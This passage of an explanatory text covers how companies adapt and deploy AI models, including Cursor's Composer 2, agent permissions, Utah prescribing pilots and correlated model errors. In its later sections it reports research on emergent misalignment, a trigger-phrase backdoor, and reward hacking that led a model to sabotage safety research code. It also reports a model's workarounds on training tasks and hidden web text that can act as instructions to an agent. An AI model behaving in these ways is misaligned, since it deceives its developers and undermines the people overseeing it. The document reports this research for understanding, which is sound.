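| Distillation | A stronger model whose output the developer may use | The ability of a smaller model |

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each token of the example answers. The accounting firm could use its old fixes as examples, but a finished fix doesn't include the searches and failed tests that led to it. To teach the model those steps, the firm would need records of whole runs. Small models trained on such records have gained only part of the benefit a scaffold provides.

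Changing every weight takes a lot of memory, because the training software stores several extra numbers for each one. In a common set-up, a model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 gigabytes to run and about 112 gigabytes to train, not counting intermediate results.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and others at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. It freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices (tables of numbers) beside each large one it modifies:

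```
W′ = W + B × A
```

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, for a total of 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Together they have 65,536 weights, or 1/256 as many as W. A condenses the 4,096 numbers entering the layer into 8, and B expands these into 4,096 corrections to the layer's output. B starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

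After training, the developer can add B × A to W, and the model runs as fast as before. Alternatively, the developer can keep one base model and switch between several adapters. Restricting training to a few directions of change can limit what the model learns. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues found that LoRA usually performed worse than full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, but did less damage to the model's other abilities.

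Continued pretraining trains a model further on text from one field, using the same next-token prediction as the first stage of its training. Training on raw text does not teach a model how to respond to requests, so developers normally use one of the other methods afterward.

Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The firm could restore its program to the state before each old bug, have the agent attempt a fix, and score each fix with the tests that its engineers wrote at the time. The model can then learn methods that no engineer demonstrated. However, training takes a lot of computation because each task requires several complete attempts, and the model can learn to exploit any flaw in the scoring.

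In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1 model. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the small model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, that model solved 47%.

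### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, combined several of these methods to make Composer 2, released in March 2026. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how Cursor adapted someone else's model to its own product.

Cursor compared possible base models on how much they knew about programming, how well they kept track of changing information, and how well they predicted the code in Cursor's own software. It also considered how efficiently it could run them. It chose Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of which are active for each token.

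The first stage was continued pretraining on a large dataset, mostly code. Cursor did most of this with sequences of about 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 256,000, and finished with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks.

To check that continued pretraining was worthwhile, Cursor ran a smaller experiment on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. It gave three copies different amounts of it, then the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Copies that were better at predicting code before reinforcement learning received higher rewards after it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment used three copies of one model, but it supports the idea that reinforcement learning works better when the model has already learned about the field.

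The second stage was reinforcement learning inside the scaffold that customers use. Cursor ran a copy of its production software so that the model would train with the same tools, including file editing, code search and a command line. The model made several attempts at each task, and the training algorithm compared those attempts.

Many training programs compare the attempts within a group by taking each score's difference from the group's average and dividing it by the group's standard deviation. This division can make a trivial fault count as much as a complete failure. If four attempts score 1, 1, 1 and 0, the successes are 0.25 above the average and the failure is 0.75 below it, and the division turns these differences into +0.58 and −1.73. If all four attempts are correct but one loses a hundredth of a point for style, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, and the results are again +0.58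 and −1.73. Cursor left out the division for this reason.

Training in the scaffold also let the model practise shortening its own history. When a task outgrew the context window, the model wrote a summary and continued from it. The final score applied to both the summary and the code, so summaries that lost important details tended to score badly. Cursor reports that this method led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than a separate prompt for summarising.

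### Behaviours that Cursor did not plan

Training Cursor's model to write correct code had side effects. The model began to leave long chains of thought in code comments, and at times it stopped using its other tools and did everything through the command line. Cursor monitored the training for such habits and added rewards to discourage them. It also rewarded good coding style and clear communication, and penalised the model for leaving items unfinished on to-do lists it had created.

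Another penalty discouraged unnecessary effort. Cursor combined the number of tokens, tool calls and turns into a single measure of effort, x, and subtracted this amount from the reward:

```
C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q))
```

The constants k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, values chosen here for easy arithmetic, the first 3 units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, while going from 99 units to 102 adds only 0.3. Training therefore strongly favored finishing easy tasks quickly but still allowed the model to keep working on hard ones. One result was that the model learned to make several tool calls at once.

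### How much the training added

Cursor tested the finished model on two public benchmarks and on CursorBench, which it built from its engineers' coding sessions. The models' developers reported the scores in brackets, usually using a different scaffold.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base model) | 36.0% | 65.1% (73.0%) | 47.3% (50.8%) |
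| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% | 66.5% (75.1%) |

Composer 2 scores 25 points higher than its base model, Kimi, on CursorBench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scores 8.6 points higher when both models run in Cursor's scaffold, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Moonshot reported for Kimi. Some of what Composer 2 learned may therefore be how to work well in Cursor's scaffold rather than how to program better, though this is still valuable to Cursor's customers, who use that scaffold.

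CursorBench is closer to everyday work than the public tests. Its typical task has a 390-character description and requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Verified. But it is Cursor's own test, run in the scaffold Composer 2 was trained in, so it favours Composer 2 over models trained elsewhere.

Cursor later published results on a revised version of the benchmark, with the average cost of a task at each model's list price:

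| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9% | $0.87 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | $0.56 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.7% | $1.92 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high effort | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum effort | 72.9% | $18.02 |

Cursor's Composer 2 did much better than its base model at a lower price. But Kimi K2.7 Code, a later model from Moonshot, matched Composer 2 within months without any of Cursor's training. A firm that makes a custom model has to keep pace with new base models, or its advantage may soon disappear.

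Composer 2.5, from May 2026, uses the same base model as Composer 2. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, its training included 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one kind of task, an agent removed a feature from a working program, and the model had to rebuild it and pass the original tests.

The model found workarounds for some of these tasks. In one case, it found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct an interface. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring agents.

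Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 by distillation, using the same model with a better prompt as the teacher. Ordinary reinforcement learning hardly corrects a single call to a tool that doesn't exist, because that call barely affects the final score of a run with hundreds of calls. Cursor therefore inserted a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and recorded how this changed the probabilities of the next tokens. It then trained the model to produce similar probabilities without the reminder.

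DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on a coding agent index from Artificial Analysis, an outside testing firm, and second on cost per task.

Cursor has since moved beyond adapting other companies' models. In July 2026 it released Grok 4.5, a broader model that it trained jointly with SpaceXAI using trillions of tokens of Cursor's data. It continued to offer Composer 2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that the training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench. In August 2026, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company.

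### How separate skills become a combined skill

To fix the invoice date, the agent has to combine reading code, writing a test and understanding time zones. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, training should raise the success rate of a single attempt but not the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Both rose for Composer 2. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush interprets this as a sign that the model was learning new solutions.

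Composer 2's training data is too varied to show where such solutions come from. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the question in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* using invented biographies, so the model could not have seen the facts before. One skill was recalling facts from training, the other was using new facts in the prompt, and the combined task needed both. For example, the prompt might include the name of a magazine's editor, and the model would have to recall that person's business partner and the partner's occupation.

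The researchers first fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, either on the two separate skills or directly on the combined task. They then tested it on three kinds of combined question:

| Fine-tuning | Familiar chain of relations | New chain of familiar relations | Chain with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Combined task | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

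Training directly on the combined task looked far better, but not on questions involving a relation, such as "advisor", that was missing from the training questions. Learning the separate skills alone was also not enough.

The models' ranking changed after reinforcement learning on the combined task. The model that had learned the separate skills improved greatly and did best on unfamiliar relations, whatever the amount of training data. The model that had started with the combined task barely improved. Models that had learned only one of the two skills also failed to generalise well. In this experiment, reinforcement learning taught models to combine the two skills only if they had already learned both.

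However, models that practise single steps do not always learn to combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks involving operations on lists and other data structures. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

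Reinforcement learning on single steps improved models' performance on those steps but carried over poorly to sequences, while reinforcement learning on sequences improved both. The difference between the two methods was largest when a task split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. On these tasks, all the models were nearly perfect on the separate steps, but the performance of the model trained only on those steps fell to almost zero on longer combined tasks.

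He and colleagues give two reasons. Errors multiply over a sequence, as in the p^t formula, and the sequence produces intermediate states that single-step training never covers. The model has to learn to continue correctly from its own earlier results.

The two studies are compatible. Cheng and colleagues taught models the separate skills and then trained them to combine those skills, while He and colleagues show what happens without the second step. Together, the studies suggest that developers should first make sure a model has the basic skills and then train it on complete tasks, which is roughly what Cursor did. But the experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and artificial tasks with a single right answer. He and colleagues found the same pattern in a pilot study of tool calls, which they describe as preliminary.

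Prompts have a similar limitation. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models examples of two simple word tasks and of the two combined. More examples of the combined task helped the models perform it, but more examples of the simple tasks usually made them worse at it, because they often carried out just one of the simple tasks. Most of the models are old by current standards, but a developer who wants a model to do two things together should probably include examples of the combination in the prompt.

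### Narrow training with broad effects

A custom model can also acquire habits that do not appear in its training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. None of the examples concerned ethics or AI.

The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including praise for dictators and claims that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The effect also appeared in open models, though usually more weakly.

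Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the requests explained that it was for a computer security class. The apparent purpose of the code therefore mattered as well as the code itself. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning on the insecure code strengthened a general tendency towards harmful behaviour, which made other harmful answers more likely too.

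The researchers also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain phrase. This model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was not. A firm that tested the model without knowing the phrase would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

Later studies made the effect stronger and found ways to reduce it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions for extreme sports. Up to 40% of the resulting models' answers were misaligned. The effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. In a larger model, a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank, was enough to cause it.

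Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that resembled a "toxic persona" and became stronger after harmful fine-tuning (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's normal behaviour, so the problem is fairly easy to fix once someone has noticed it.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was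 acceptable greatly reduced the other misbehaviour, although the cheating continued. If nobody catches them, workarounds like those of Composer 2.5 could therefore lead to wider misbehaviour as well as spoiling a few training tasks.

The benefits of training can also carry over to situations unlike those in the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved in a test built from fictional dilemmas. Training a model to give people good advice about their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test almost to zero, even though its role in the test was quite different. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why.

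Training directly on situations similar to the test was less useful, because it improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that direct training on a task produced high scores on familiar questions but poor scores on unfamiliar ones. A firm that makes a custom model should therefore test much more than the skill it meant to add. For example, if the accounting firm trained its model on old fixes that contain careless security mistakes, a test of bug fixing alone would not reveal what else had changed.

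### Families of derived models

Many developers publish their custom models, which others then modify. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. They reconstructed family trees using the labels that link a model to its parent.

One tree, which starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, has 147 members over five generations. Eighteen of them come directly from Granite 3.1. Five of these are fine-tuned versions, and the other 13 are quantized versions, which store the weights with less precision to save memory. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own.

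The published descriptions of two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent's. These descriptions include the models' languages and licences, but not their behaviour. Descendants tend to support fewer languages, usually keeping English, and to have shorter documentation. Their licences often become more permissive, sometimes contrary to the original model's terms. Someone who downloads a fourth-generation model may therefore know little about how it was trained or what they can legally do with it.

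Counting models says little about which ones people use, since many have hardly any users. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, examined downloads instead. They had people label 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads. The table gives the share of downloads that went to models made with each method:

| Method | Up to 2022 | 2025 |
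|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, such as LoRA | 0.7% | 8.8% |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Merging the weights of several models | 0.0% | 1.3% |

One model can appear in several rows, so the shares cannot be added to get a total for derived models. Quantization, the most common modification, usually involves no further training and aims to make a model cheaper to run while preserving what it can do. Three organisations that mainly repackage models in this way accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, because one copy may serve one hobbyist or a million customers.

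The developer of a closed product can hide which base model it used. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 did not mention its base model, Kimi, and that the company confirmed using Kimi only after users had found references to it. One of Cursor's founders called the omission "a miss". Many products may depend on the same few base models without their customers knowing.

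### When a modifier becomes the provider

If a derived model causes harm, regulators need to know who is responsible. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission explains when these duties pass to a firm that modifies someone else's model. The Commission presumes that they do if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

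Even then, the modifier has to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

Composer 2 can illustrate the arithmetic. According to eWeek, Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, put Kimi's share of Composer 2's total training compute at roughly a quarter and attributed the rest to Cursor's own work. If the total is 1, then:

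```
added compute / original compute = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3
```

The modification used three times the original model's training compute, which is nine times the threshold. A modifier exceeds the threshold when the base model accounts for less than 75% of the total training compute.

Robinson's figure is not enough to determine Cursor's legal position, because it is rough and it is unclear what it includes. Reinforcement learning, for example, uses compute both to generate attempts and to update the weights, and a company might count either or both. The Act's duties also depend on whether and how a firm puts a model on the EU market.

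Repeated modification complicates the one-third rule. If five developers modify a model in turn, each adding 20% to the compute used to train the version it received, none of them adds a third. But the final model has used about 2.5 times as much training compute as the original.

A greater difficulty is that compute may be a poor guide to how much a model has changed. One of the open models in the insecure-code experiments belonged to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which was trained on about 18 trillion tokens. If each of the 6,000 examples had 500 tokens, the fine-tuning covered 3 million tokens, or about one six-millionth as many. Training compute for a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the fine-tuning used around one two-millionth of the compute needed to reach the threshold, yet it changed how the model answered questions on unrelated subjects.

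Further training can also use a lot of compute and bring only a small gain on a benchmark. Cursor's training used about three times as much compute as training Kimi K2.5 itself, but it raised the SWE-bench Multilingual score by less than a point over Moonshot's own result. A new scaffold uses no training compute, yet Davidson and colleagues found that some scaffolds improved results as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would have.

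Compute has practical advantages as a threshold. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and it doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark. It also spares the great majority of modifiers from proving that their changes are minor. It works less well when the original developer has not published how much compute it used.

However, the threshold is only a presumption. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which regulators assess case by case. The firm's lawyers have seen institutions use fairly little data and far less than a third of the original compute to substantially change what an open model could do. They think such an institution could become a provider while well below the threshold.

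## What a product adds to a model, and what products share

Before selling a working agent, a company has to decide who may use it, which accounts and records it can reach, which of its actions need a person's approval, what to charge, and who is responsible for its mistakes. These decisions don't change the model's weights, but they largely determine how much harm a mistake can do.

### The same mistake with different permissions

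In 2026 OpenAI let some ChatGPT users connect their bank accounts. Quartz (2026) reported that ChatGPT can read balances and transactions but cannot move money. If the model misreads a bill, the user gets bad advice and may ignore it, but an agent with permission to pay could make a mistaken payment.

According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, OpenAI's earlier agent Operator once spent $31 on a dozen eggs. ChatGPT's later agent mode asks the user before it makes a purchase or sends an email, so the user could refuse a similarly overpriced purchase.

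Approval helps only if the user can recognise the mistake. Most people would notice the price of the eggs. But OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent that finds a price cut on a television, checks the shop's price-match policy and requests a refund once the user approves. A user who hasn't read the policy can't easily tell whether the claim is valid.

### A prescribing pilot in Utah

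In October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. If ordinary software enforces the list, the system cannot prescribe an opioid even when the model makes a serious error.

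Physician review loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. How much can the early stages reveal? The table assumes one prescription per patient and a physician who spots every mistake:

| True rate of wrong prescriptions | Chance of seeing one in the first 100 | Chance of seeing one in the first 500 |
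|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The early stages should therefore expose common faults, but a rare fault will probably first appear once physicians see only a sample. The short list of treatments still limits the damage then.

Utah has approved other prescribing pilots with different limits. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for $4 each. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article from the law firm Dinsmore, physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then review a random sample of about 10%. The price helps explain why they stop reviewing every renewal. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, a two-minute review costs $5, more than the patient pays. Reviewing one renewal in ten lowers the average to 50 cents. Legion Health's system renews certain psychiatric drugs but, according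 to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, cannot diagnose, start a treatment or change a dose. A single model could in principle run all three services.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board raised concerns about the Doctronic pilot in a letter, which the Utah Department of Commerce answers in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". Dinsmore says the main legal concern is that the system practices medicine, since it makes decisions that the law reserves for licensed professionals.

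The state deals with this by relaxing particular rules for a limited time. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) exempts Nolla for 12 months, and only for the services in its proposal. Under the agreement, Nolla may not sell patients' data or use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output. The state expressly does not endorse the technology.

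### An assistant with thousands of apps

OpenAI's Dots can take a much wider range of actions. A Dot is a personal agent that keeps working between chats. At launch in September 2026, it ran on GPT-6 Astra, had its own cloud computer and browser, and could connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. It can browse, send email and make purchases through the accounts its user connects. Nolla can test its system on every treatment it may prescribe, but OpenAI can't test Dots as exhaustively because 4,000 apps make about eight million possible pairs. It has to rely on more general rules.

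A Dot has read-only tools when it does background research on its own initiative. Users can also write Custom Rules that block certain actions or require approval for them, and a Dot always leaves password changes to the user. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a Dot acts. In the US, users approve purchases through a feature called Wallet.

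Since 2 December 2026, Dots have also been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves the sign-in once, and the Dot stays signed in until the session expires. That approval gives the Dot access to the site, so its later actions there depend on the other rules. A web page might also contain hidden text that the model treats as an instruction. OpenAI says its protections reduce this risk but do not remove it.

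OpenAI offered Dots first to Pro subscribers partly because they need a lot of computing power, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026). The Pro plan starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, 2026). OpenAI says efficiency gains allowed it to extend Dots later to the cheaper Plus plan.

Default settings also matter, because changing one can give thousands of employees an agent at once. At launch, a company on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan had to switch Dots on for its staff. From 18 November, they became available unless an administrator opted out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

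Nolla relies on physicians to catch mistakes, because they can judge a prescription better than most patients. OpenAI relies on the Dot's user, who knows best which flight or sofa they wanted. But the user may be a poor judge of security, and can loosen the rules without first seeing the Dot handle 500 cases.

Responsibility for a Dot's mistakes is also less clearly defined than in Nolla's agreement. *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, concerns a rival agent, but it holds any organisation that develops or deploys agents responsible for complying with data protection law. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". Data protection law does not settle, however, who pays when an agent orders the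 wrong sofa with the user's approval.

### Who can see a fault, and who can fix it

OpenAI makes both Dots and its underlying model. More often, one company develops the model, another builds an application on it, and a customer uses the result. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) argues that chat interfaces have weakened the connection between people who build models and people who apply them. A team that built an older kind of model to detect fraud had to study fraud closely, often alongside the staff who would use it. A language model's developer can sell it to a bank without knowing anything about the bank's customers. This separation saves a great deal of work, but the paper notes that faults in the layers it hides still affect the result, and people may need to understand those layers to correct them.

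Suppose an acne app prescribes a cream to a patient who is allergic to it. The patient may have left the allergy off the form, the app may have failed to include it in the prompt, or the model may have overlooked it. Each party sees only part of this:

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, and perhaps the text of the call | The weights, the filters and who has access |
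| Application maker | The form, the prompt, the output and any complaints | The prompt, the tools, the approval rules and the choice of model |
| Patient | The prescription and the reaction to it | Their own answers, and whether to keep using the app |

The application maker is often in the best position to act, even when the model is at fault. It can't directly change a closed model's weights, but it can add a few lines of ordinary code to check each prescription against the patient's allergies. The model's developer could train the model to make fewer such mistakes in every product that uses it, if it hears about them.

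OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells application makers to consider whether a model suits their purpose and to test it on a wide range of inputs. OpenAI also keeps some control under its *Safety checks*, which allow it to hold back a response while it runs further checks, or to block one of an application's users from its models altogether. That user may then lose service even though the application maker has changed nothing.

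Developers cannot look for misuse without seeing what passes through the model. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* says that some recent deployments of leading models have required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content for safety monitoring, which conflicts with many organisations' duties. Under its agreement with Utah, for example, Nolla may share patients' data with technical providers that act strictly on its behalf. A model supplier that kept patients' messages for its own monitoring might not qualify.

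The chain can be longer with open models, because other organisations often compress or adapt a model before anyone builds a product on it. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. An application maker who suspects that the training data caused a fault will often be unable to check.

### When a supplier changes or withdraws a model

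A new version of a model can break a product even if it is better overall. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of programs GPT-4 wrote that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version put extra formatting marks around the code. A programmer would hardly have noticed the marks, but software that ran the answer unedited would have failed.

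Application makers can often avoid such surprises by choosing a dated version of a model, which stays the same until the supplier withdraws it. They then have to move to another model, usually by a deadline the supplier sets.

The maker of the accounting firm's bug-fixing product might test the old and new models on 1,000 past bugs and find that the old model fixes 900 and the new one 920. The new model might have fixed 50 bugs that the old one didn't but failed on 30 that the old one fixed. If most of those 30 involve tax records, the accounting firm could be worse off with the new model. Repeating the tests would show how many of the 80 differences are due to chance.

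The maker may also need to rewrite prompts and tool descriptions that it tailored to the old model's behavior. If it trained a LoRA adapter, it must train a new one, because the adapter's corrections apply to the old weights. Its cost per task may change too. A cautious maker would first have the new model propose fixes without applying them, and would keep the old model available for as long as the supplier allows.

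The timing of a model replacement matters most for a product that has already loosened its checks. If a prescribing service replaced its model after the 500th patient, physicians might only ever review a weekly sample of the new model's prescriptions. The first 500 cases, handled by the old model, would be weak evidence about the new model's mistakes, so it would be safer to have physicians approve every prescription in advance again. Nolla's agreement requires written approval from all parties for changes to the methods and safety protocol in its proposal, which could delay a replacement.

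A company that has downloaded an open model can keep using its copy whatever the developer does, but it has to run the model itself and find its own way to correct faults.

### Faults that many products share

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) uses "homogenisation" to mean the spread of the same few methods of building machine-learning systems across many applications. When many products depend on the same few models, they can inherit the same defects.

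Suppose ten companies each use a product that fails on 1% of cases. The table compares products that fail independently with products whose failures all come from one shared fault. In the middle column, half of each product's failures come from a shared fault and half are its own.

| | Independent failures | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of products that fail on a case | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
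| Chance that at least one fails | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10^20 | 0.5% | 1% |

The average number of failures is the same in every column, so testing the products one at a time would not distinguish the columns, but the difference is large for the people affected. If ten companies each use one of the products to screen job applications, an applicant wrongly rejected by one company can normally try the other nine. With a fully shared fault, all ten would wrongly reject the same 10,000 out of a million applicants. A patient who seeks a second opinion from another app would have the same problem.

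Products built on the same model don't necessarily fail together, because their prompts, tools and checks differ. For example, an allergy check in one acne app would catch a mistake that another app let through. Products built on different models can still share faults, because developers often train their models on similar data and sometimes on the output of one another's models.

Elliot Kim and colleagues measured this overlap across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors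 even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that a second model fails when the first one does. Some of the agreement may also come from flawed questions, since good models will agree on an answer that a mistaken answer key marks wrong. Both studies predate the current leading models, but they suggest that switching to another supplier, or taking a vote among several models, will remove fewer mistakes than the independent column implies.

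Dependence on a few developers is not inevitable. Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of open-model downloads before late 2022, but that developers outside the top 20 later increased their share from about 20% to over half. In these figures, downloads of an adapted model count toward the developer of its base model. The researchers add that DeepSeek and Qwen may be starting a new period of concentration. Download counts also don't measure the use of closed models, on which many commercial products depend.

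Bommasani and colleagues recognised that homogenisation also has benefits, because an improvement to a shared model can reach everything built on it. Sharing a model can also help people find faults. Suppose ten products use the same model, each handles 1,000 cases a day, and a fault affects one case in 10,000. The fault will appear about once every ten days in any one product, but about once a day across all ten. If all ten companies report problems to the supplier, the supplier may recognise the pattern early and repair the model once for everyone. Ten companies with separate models would each have to find and repair their own faults.

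This advantage depends on the reports reaching the supplier and the repair reaching the products. A product that uses a dated snapshot, a downloaded copy or a derived model keeps the fault until the product's maker updates the model. Products that always use the newest version get the repair at once, along with any new faults it introduces.

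## Predicting what a new model will be able to do

Developers can predict a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text, quite well before they train it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that loss improves predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute, but that specific capabilities do not. Developers can therefore invest in a larger model with less risk, but it is hard to foresee what will happen when people use it.

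Ganguli and colleagues give three-digit addition as an example of a skill that improves abruptly as models get larger. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. Similarly, versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, but the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a specific skill to predicting the weather on one day, which is harder than predicting the average for a season.

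To predict how useful a model will be, a forecaster has to estimate its loss from compute, its benchmark scores from its loss, and its performance in a working system from those scores. Each step adds its own error.

### From compute to loss

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 10% gives 2.30. The average over many tokens is the pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity.

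A scaling law is a formula that relates this loss to the resources used in training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most common form, which in simpler notation is:

```
L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b
```

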